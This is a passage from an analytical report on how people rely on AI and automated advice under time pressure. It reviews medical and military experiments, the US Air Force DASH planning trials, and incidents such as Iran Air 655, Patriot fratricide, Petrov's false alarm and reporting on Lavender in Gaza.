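This measure always gives a number between 0 and 1, but it counts a change in either direction as reliance. Suppose an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and she ignores it. If her second answer is equally likely to be 35% or 45%, her measured reliance averages 0.21. If time pressure doubles the variation, so that she says 30% or 50%, the average rises to 0.38, although she still ignores the AI. Some of the measured rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may therefore come from less consistent estimates.

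The researchers also estimated how well the first answer and the AI's estimate each predicted the second answer. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's first answer fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This analysis has a similar weakness: if hurried first answers are noisier, they predict the second answers less well, and some of their weight shifts to the AI's estimate because it is correlated with the truth.

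*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* looks at cases where the AI repeated an expert's mistake. Its participants, images and procedure match those of the later paper, so it appears to be another analysis of the same experiment. When the AI's wrong estimate was within 15 points of the expert's own wrong estimate, in the same direction, experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 and their own first estimate 0.25. When the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI was close to their first estimate (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24). An AI that makes the same errors as a doctor can make her more confident in them, which is a form of the correlation neglect described earlier.

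The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen this false confirmation. Instead, the link between the first gap (between the expert's own estimate and the AI's) and the final gap (between the expert's second estimate and the AI's) weakened from 0.65 to 0.56. They suggest that hurried experts accepted advice whether or not it agreed with them. More simply, the link can be read as roughly the share of the first gap that remained, which means experts closed about 35% of the gap without the countdown and 44% with it. A general rise in reliance on the AI would produce the same weaker link, so the result does not show that time pressure made people less prone to false confirmation.

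### Which answer comes first

In the pathology experiment, the experts had two weeks to forget their first answers and saw the advice from the start of the second round, so they could easily anchor on it. Other experiments asked for an answer immediately before showing the advice. The results can look contradictory unless we account for this difference in order.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, participants predicted students' performance and saw an AI's prediction from the start. When they had more time, they moved further away from predictions that were wrong. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants did tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating how many objects were in view. They answered first, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided whether to change their answer. Those who had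 longer for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) reconcile the two results in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* by pointing out that people short of time stayed close to whichever answer came first. This was the AI's prediction in the student task and the participant's own answer in Cao and colleagues' tasks.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested both orders with the same task in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Members of the public played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they had to use a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules to find the best of several medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for the second-best,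 so the AI alone would have scored 70%.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some saw no clocks. Others saw one clock for the whole session and another that counted down 60 seconds for each alien, turned red at zero and then counted the overrun. Participants who answered before seeing the advice had another 20 seconds to reconsider. No one had to stop at zero.

| | Score, no clocks → clocks | Seconds per alien, no clocks → clocks | Share of bad advice followed, no clocks → clocks |
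|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after an answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the AI's advice came first, time pressure increased the share of bad advice (a wrong or second-best medicine) that people followed, by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). When the advice came after people had given an initial answer, the increase was smaller, and Swaroop and colleagues describe it as marginal.

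Yet time pressure lowered the scores of people with advice by only three points, compared with 15 points for people without AI. Advice shown first raised scores by 23 points under time pressure, instead of 11. People followed more bad advice, but the AI could get most answers right when they had no time to work them out.

Showing the advice first also saved time. At these average speeds, a person under time pressure would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points. If she had to answer before seeing the advice, she would treat about 22 aliens and earn about 17 points, but she would lose only about 5 points to wrong or second-best treatments instead of 8. Answering first is better if the patients she does not reach can safely wait, but probably not if they may die waiting.

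The rates of following bad advice include cases where a person would have made the same mistake alone. Time pressure made people without AI much less accurate, and some of their extra mistakes would presumably have matched the AI's. So the 18-point increase may overstate how much more the advice influenced people in a hurry.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, the use of bad advice shown first rose only slightly, from 51% to 56%, and the rise was not statistically significant. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and they kept working fast after the clock disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If clinicians behave similarly, habits from a busy shift could last into a quiet one, though an online game is weak evidence for that.

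Participants also differed widely from the average. Swaroop and colleagues split them in half by how often they followed bad advice. The half who followed it less did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, even under time pressure. The other half did not beat the AI. The researchers then sorted people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes only and found the same pattern in the last ten. Time pressure therefore did not rule out complementarity, at least on puzzles where the AI gave a reason that people could check quickly.

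### What each deadline cut short

Each experiment shortened a different part of the decision, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

| Experiment | What the person saw or did first | What the deadline shortened | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciding Fast and Slow* | Saw the AI's prediction | Time to move away from it | Stayed closer to wrong predictions |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Saw the AI's estimate beside the image | Time to examine both | Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 |
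| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Saw the recommendation with the puzzle | Time to solve the puzzle and check the advice | Followed bad advice more often |
| Swaroop and colleagues, answer first | Gave an answer | Time for the answer and for reconsidering it | Followed bad advice slightly more often |
| Cao and colleagues, final decision | Gave an answer | Time to reconsider it | Usually followed the advice less |
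| Cao and colleagues, observation | Looked at the problem without advice | Time before the first answer | Depended on the task |

People who have less time before their first answer should be less sure of it, which gives them a reason to accept advice afterwards. But if they also have less time after the advice, they cannot do much with it, so they keep their answer. The timers Swaroop and colleagues used shortened both stages, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

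Time pressure does not always strengthen anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of consumers' price judgements in which it made no significant difference. Most participants in the experiments on student performance, puzzles and counting were not experts, who may recognise the right answer almost at once and so be less affected by a deadline.

### Reliable and unreliable aids

In an experiment by Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid. The researchers varied the time available and the aid's reliability. Participants with less time depended on the aid more. This improved the joint result when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable, which matches the pattern in the two columns of the 80/90 example.

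Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could be used to stop people from rejecting a very reliable aid. This would work only while the aid stayed reliable. People who follow an aid because they have no time to check it will not notice when a new kind of target or a changed sensor makes it less accurate. The benefit also comes from the person doing less, so if a hurried team succeeds because the aid is accurate, the person may be adding very little.

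People may also ask for more help when time is short. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), participants in a simulation of missile-strike planning matched missiles to missions and could use an automated tool. When the researchers changed the time requirements towards the end of the mission, participants used the tool significantly more often, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly. The pressure always came late, so some of the increase may have come from growing familiarity with the tool.

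Experiments have found different effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was critical, and they suggest that the effect may depend on the task. People may rely less on advice under time pressure because using it takes time. Someone who can see a target faster than she can read a recommendation may save time by not reading it. The same deadline could make her more likely to follow a simple coloured box but less likely to follow a paragraph of text.

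### Two minutes in a trauma room

Trauma teams have to decide whether an injured child needs blood while they are still learning what is wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated this with 35 clinicians, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, from six American healthcare organisations. Each clinician listened to 12 cases based on real patients and decided, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The spoken reports lasted 73 to 108 seconds, and the clinicians had another 30 seconds afterwards to finish answering.

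In three cases, they had no AI support. In another three, a display summarised the findings as the report went along and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers generated these themselves and made a quarter of them wrong.

The cases were deliberately difficult, and clinicians without AI got only about 56% of the decisions right. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone, which was not a significant difference. Neither kind of support changed how long the clinicians took.

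However, the recommendations cannot explain all of the gain. In 134 of the 408 decisions where a recommendation was due, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Clinicians also settled on some answers during the spoken report, before they could see any recommendation. These early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 56% in the cases without AI. The summary does not seem to explain this difference, because it was on the screen in both AI conditions and early answers in the cases with only a summary were right 55% of the time. Some of the measured benefit may therefore come from chance or from differences between the cases.

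In the trauma experiment, clinicians seldom changed an answer they had already chosen after seeing the recommendation. They kept a wrong answer 51 times and corrected it 15 times when the recommendation was right, and they kept a right answer 29 times and gave it up twice when the recommendation was wrong. This resembles what Cao and colleagues found when people had little time to revise. But every case in the trauma experiment had a time limit, so we cannot tell whether the clinicians would have been more open to the advice without one. They were also experts, who might have trusted their own judgement even with more time.

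The experiment does show that advice is hard to time in an emergency. In about half of the decisions, clinicians chose their first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the hospital's first vital signs, but before hearing the physical examination findings. AI advice can be better if it comes after the examination, but many clinicians will have made up their minds by then. Earlier advice may influence more decisions but be less accurate. Radiology mostly avoids this problem because software can process a scan before the radiologist opens it.

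### Is a countdown like a heavy caseload?

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists rarely work against a timer for each image. Their deadlines come from the number of specimens they have to finish, so they can divide their time as they choose, which they couldn't do with a timer for each image.

Suppose a pathologist has 200 seconds for 20 images. A countdown on each image would give her ten seconds for each. If she controls the pace, she might spend four seconds on each of 15 clear images and have 28 seconds for each of the five difficult ones, where checking is most useful. The readers in the German screening programme also varied their pace, spending about six times as long on examinations in the safety-net group as on those tagged "normal".

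This freedom helps only if she can tell which images are difficult. If she uses the AI to decide, then when it wrongly marks an image as needing no attention, it can give her bad advice and also lead her to look least carefully at that image. A countdown experiment cannot detect this effect because it gives everyone the same time for every image.

A real caseload can also put doctors under more time pressure than a countdown in an experiment. The timed part of the pathology experiment covered ten images per round, while a real caseload can last all day. Doctors get tired and lose time to interruptions, and those who fall behind have less time for their last patients. Lateness had few consequences in the experiments, where experts could submit an answer after the countdown and participants treating aliens could let the clock run past zero. The trauma experiment had a firmer limit, but clinicians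 ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions.

The alien task looks more like a caseload because participants tried to treat as many patients as they could in a shift. But participants with and without clocks both had 20-minute sessions, so the comparison measures the effect of showing people the time, not of giving them more work.

In the hospital system that introduced an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's reported clots as their workload grew. They may have relied on it more because they were busier, or because they had learned that it was usually right. Hospital records capture real workloads but cannot separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to randomly vary the number of scans, let radiologists divide their time freely, and check the cases where they and the AI disagreed against a later diagnosis.

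## How do people respond to AI advice in military experiments?

In the largest military experiment, an aircraft-recognition task, people usually kept their first answer after receiving the AI's advice. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education, though the experiment cannot show that military training was the reason. In the US Air Force's planning trials, AI systems produced plans far faster than people, but there is much less evidence on whether the plans were better.

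### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants compared the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail with a guide.

Participants began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback on whether they were right. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. A supposed team member, described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. In about one in nine rounds, they received no recommendation and their first answer was final.

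Some participants, chosen at random, read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others read that it was still in training. The accuracy of each piece of advice was also random, so the adviser was right only about half the time, whatever the description. This gave the researchers plenty of errors to study, but no air force would knowingly use a system that was wrong so often.

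Most participants were not good at the task either, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so following wrong advice here was often a sensible response to misleading information.

People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for a human analyst when they believed the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when they believed it was still in training. People who had done well in practice switched less often. After AI advice, those with a perfect practice score switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong.

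Participants also switched about 3 percentage points more often in the last five rounds, which were harder. This is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure, because the researchers changed the time limit and the images together. In the harder images, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not have fully checked the advice even with unlimited time. The experiments described earlier that changed only the time available are better evidence.

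### Is a little knowledge of AI dangerous?

Horowitz and Kahn's best-known claim is that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias. They measured AI background with an index that combined a short quiz with questions about exposure to AI, programming and the use of AI products. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

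However, the curve includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. If the extra switches at the peak mostly corrected mistakes, people with a little knowledge used the AI better than people with none.

Another of their analyses separates good switches from bad ones among people who scored poorly in practice. About half of the switches after AI advice were corrections among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This supports the idea that people who know a lot about AI use its advice better, but not the idea that a little knowledge does harm.

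The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1. People with more AI background may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they do online surveys, because they gained that background outside the experiment.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main comparison included only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against the picture.

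| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures in the third and last rows differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model of the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials had wrong advice, their 20 errors are 7.8% of those 258 trials. The same calculation for the civilians gives 18.0%. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to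 AI, but this seems to change the figures very little.

The better figures for judging how people respond to wrong advice are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). The two intervals do not overlap.

### Did both groups reject right advice equally often?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were as averse to algorithms as civilians, because the two groups rejected correct advice at almost identical rates. The counts suggest a different explanation. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations.

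The likely reason is that the researchers defined following advice as switching to match it. A cadet who correctly says "enemy" and then gets the same answer from the AI has nothing to switch. If such trials count as not following the advice, agreement with the AI is classified as algorithm aversion.

The paper describes including only trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and should have received AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524 trials. The paper reports 516, although the advice should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of the 524. So the researchers seem to have counted trials in which the advice matched the first answer as aversion, though the paper does not say so.

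We can roughly correct the published rates by assuming that first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds. Right advice would then have agreed with about 199 of the cadets' first answers and contradicted 59. The counts imply that cadets switched to the right answer 29 times, so they rejected about half of the advice that could have helped them. For civilians, the same method gives 78 switches out of 382 chances, a rejection rate of about 80%, or 72% if their accuracy had improved to 65% by the test rounds. Cadets may therefore have rejected helpful advice much less often than civilians, even though the published rates are nearly identical.

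By these counts, the advice lowered civilians' accuracy by about 4 percentage points, because they corrected about 78 mistakes but made 143 new ones. Cadets corrected about 29 and made 20 new ones, so their accuracy stayed about the same, which is a respectable result given that the advice was right half the time.

### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and instruction in AI may make cadets better at judging advice, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. All cadets learn about military technology and working with AI, and they knew more about AI than the civilians. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans on balance, while civilians clearly leaned toward agreeing.

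Skill at the task is a simpler explanation. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians did little better than chance. People who can recognise the aircraft have a reason to keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it, regardless of what they have learned about AI.

The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores. This counts against the skill explanation, but not decisively, because a score out of five is a crude measure of ability. Someone who guesses every time has almost a one in five chance of getting at least four right, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill. The statistical model does not directly support the training explanation either, since AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers adjusted for group.

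The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In those three years, anyone could have learned to be more careful with an AI's answer by using chatbots that sometimes make things up. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the cadets had passed a selective admissions process before receiving any training.

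No one assigned people to training at random. A fairer test would give some cadets a course on AI before the task and others the same course afterwards. The trial of AI-trained physicians described earlier could not measure the effect of training either, because it had no untrained group.

The cadets switched more often when they were told the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when they were told it was still in training (4.6%), while the civilians switched about equally often in both conditions. (The paper gives higher overall rates in its summary tables, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, and doesn't explain the difference.) Trusting a better-tested adviser more is sensible if the claims about testing are true, but in this experiment the claims were unrelated to the quality of the advice, so the cadets gained nothing by it.

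Cadets also followed human analysts (6.1% of the time) about as often as they followed the AI (6.5%). What the researchers call automation bias may therefore be largely a willingness to take advice from either source.

### What officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are more senior than cadets. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, gives a sample of nearly one hundred officers. Each rated nine scenarios, for a total of more than 800 ratings. The officers were a convenience sample and do not represent the whole US military.

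The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success. Lushenko argues that these results contradict the view that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

It shows that officers have conditions for trusting AI, but they were rating descriptions of systems, and none of them had to decide whether a particular recommendation was wrong. An officer can sincerely prefer human control and still accept a bad recommendation when she is busy. People can also reject AI before it has a chance to help. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions an earlier US test of AI assistants in fighter jets in which a pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because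 he was convinced it would endanger him.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI on harder work than recognising aircraft. In two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software companies build tools for battle managers, the staff who coordinate aircraft and weapons. The tools propose courses of action, which are plans for achieving a commander's aim.

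The second trial, in July 2025, covered choosing a weapon for an already identified target. Six industry teams and one military team took part, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The third trial, later that year, involved more complex plans, such as one covering a bomber's route, refuelling and protection. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the Air Force's own account, adds that British and Canadian personnel joined that trial.

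| Trial | Time to produce plans, AI and people | Quality of plans, AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | About 8 seconds and 16 minutes | "On par" |
| DASH 3 | Under a minute and about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best AI and 48% for people |

Measurement error could hardly explain such a large difference in speed. But the difference covers only the time needed to produce plans, and someone still has to check them. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the trials, told The War Zone that the software in DASH 2 produced ten plans where people produced three. If an operator needs a minute to check each plan, checking ten takes about ten minutes, which uses up most of the time saved.

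The official counts are much higher. The U.S. Department of War reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At a minute each, checking 300 solutions would take five hours. An operator would have to let software shorten the list first, and would never see most of the solutions.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Officials said the software was as accurate as people in DASH 2, but Claude said that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. He attributed some of the problems to the short time developers had to build in checks. According to the Department of War's announcement, a single adjustment would have raised one algorithm's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, which suggests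 that such errors can be easy to fix once someone has found them.

In DASH 3, the best system scored 97% and the humans scored 48%, but this compares the best of several systems with typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reports only that "at least one" of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans, not how the others did. A commander choosing a system before a battle would not know how each one would perform on the problems she was about to face.

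The simulation also could not fully include weather, which had caused trouble before, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. An AI that overlooks clouds might therefore have scored better in DASH 3 than it would in the field. A valid plan may also be riskier or slower than an alternative.

The Air Force ran the trials and evaluated the plans itself. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force's research laboratory, collected the data on operators in DASH 2. The announcements do not report how many plans evaluators judged in DASH 3, whether the evaluators knew which plans came from an AI, or why trained personnel produced invalid plans more than half the time. Unfamiliar problems or a tight schedule may have caused the invalid plans.

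The published figures compare the software's plans with people's plans, but do not measure the quality of the final decisions people made with the software's help. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told DVIDS that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" that gave operators something to build on. Operators who fixed the remaining 20% could do better than either people or the software alone, while those who approved plans without noticing the faults might do no better than the software.

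Later trials have not yet settled this. In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger trial called MASH. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes its director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that early results again showed much faster decisions, but that analysis of the data was still under way. In another trial, described in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew while researchers measured the operators' workload. One researcher said that well-designed tools can free up attention for other tasks, but it is still unknown whether operators used any attention this freed to check the AI's plans.

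## What has happened in real military decisions made at speed?

Military crews with only minutes to decide have misread accurate data and accepted false alarms, killing pilots from their own side and airline passengers. At least once, an officer rejected a false alarm that might have led to nuclear war. The automated systems in the three older cases below followed rules written by engineers, rather than learning from examples as modern AI does. AI-assisted systems have since helped choose targets in Gaza and Iran, but most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from unnamed sources.

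### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis air-defence system recorded what the sensors detected and which buttons the crew pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those recordings with the crew's testimony for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

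The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when its radar picked up the airliner. Seven minutes and five seconds later, the crew decided to fire. Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about four minutes. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers spent most of those minutes dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and he had ordered a turn so sharp that equipment fell around the control room.

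| | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude shortly before launch | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising, to almost 13,000 feet |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Transponder signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code that civilian and military aircraft both use |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. A transponder answers a radio signal with a code, and one operator's console sent signals to a fixed area unless he moved that area by hand. He selected the airliner as it took off but kept the signals aimed around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Military aircraft also use that airport, and the weather that day could have carried a reply from one on the ground. The operator saw the code once and announced an F-14, and a colleague labeled the airliner as one on the ship's large screen.

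The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain, because the sailor who made most of them had a readout in front of him that would have shown the altitude rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously makes the data fit. Fogarty thought the sailor might also have confused altitude with range, which was falling.

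The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed these reports on without checking his own readout. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Checking would have taken only a glance, so lack of time does not fully explain his mistake. The displays made the mistake easier to miss, since the large screen that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time.

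Rogers did show some restraint. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. When an officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. He fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away, because his defences would work less well at closer range.

Fogarty found no negligence. He thought stress and lack of time had played a large part, and he held Iran partly responsible because it had let an airliner fly over a battle. When some of his findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data.

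Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the matter, because an attacker could also have climbed or used a civilian code. American guidance in the Gulf labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", a rule that Crist then set out to correct. If Crowe was right, accurate reports would have saved the airliner only by overcoming the assumption that it was hostile.

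### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

The Navy's investigation does not support the claim in some later accounts that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and that the crew overruled it. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge that. The only identification in the system was the crew's own label, "F-14".

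Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's position, altitude, speed and transponder code, all of which fitted an airliner. Fogarty concluded that a captain who had relied only on the system's data might not have fired. The crew therefore misused accurate information, but they did not reject a recommendation, because Aegis had not made one.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, gives a different reason for the reports that the airliner was descending. Two ships had tracked the airliner under different numbers, 4474 and 4131. The computers settled on 4131 and reassigned 4474 to an American jet far away, which was descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him it was descending at 450 knots.

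Fogarty had ruled out the possibility that two aircraft shared a number at the same time. But his timeline shows that the number 4474 had moved from the airliner to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. It also shows that a crew member selected that number for five seconds about two minutes before the launch. The distant jet was then flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. If Cox is right, part of the fault lies with software that reused a number during an emergency.

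The crew of the USS Sides, a less advanced frigate nearby, tracked the same aircraft. Cox writes that its commander, David Carlson, correctly judged it to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily and gave off no signals typical of an F-14. Carlson did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis system gave the crew a better picture than he had.

Some of the time pressure also came from earlier decisions. According to Cox, the Vincennes had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders, and the Navy at first withheld this. Crowe noted that Aegis's long-range radar normally gives a crew more time, but that this advantage shrinks close to an enemy airfield.

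### Patriot and friendly aircraft

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air-defence system acted on incorrect output from its software. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting him, but nobody was killed.

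In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading towards the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed, so they fired.

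The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. It criticised the computer's criteria for classifying missiles, and training that taught crews to recognise threats but not false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which left the crew without a full picture of the aircraft nearby. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed very dangerous.

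In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system had worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for an attack by many missiles at once, but Patriot units in Iraq engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

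Those numbers make false alarms a serious problem even for very accurate software. Suppose Patriot's computer recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew that considered only how rarely the software misclassified an aircraft would trust its alarms too much. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

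### Petrov and the false missile warning

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. A missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need much of that time to choose a response, so Petrov had only a few minutes to report. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

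In later interviews, Stanislav Petrov gave several reasons for judging the 1983 missile warning to be false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Soviet ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, had detected nothing. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

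Petrov overrode the warning because he could compare it with data from a different kind of sensor and with what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably begin. The crew that fired on the Tornado had no second source to check. The officer who advised Rogers had a second source, his own readout, but did not look at it.

Petrov's job also differed from that of Rogers and the Patriot crews, because he could not launch anything and his report was itself advice to the people above him. Nobody knows whether they would have retaliated if he had passed the warning on, since they might have waited for the ground radars to confirm it. He later said he had thought the warning was about as likely to be real as false.

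The Soviet Union never published an inquiry. The story became public only in the 1990s, and it relies largely on the accounts of Petrov and his former commander, Yuri Votintsev. Petrov is also famous because he turned out to be right. His case shows that a person can reject a false warning under great pressure, but we cannot estimate from one case how often others would do the same. We also cannot use the shootings of friendly or civilian aircraft to estimate how often crews decide correctly, because correct decisions seldom lead to an inquiry.

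### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in the war in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the outlets that Lavender used data about Gaza's residents to rate how likely each person was to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

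Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said a sample check had found that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were marked by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, whose experiment with West Point cadets appears above, concluded from later reporting that the first accounts were likely incorrect.

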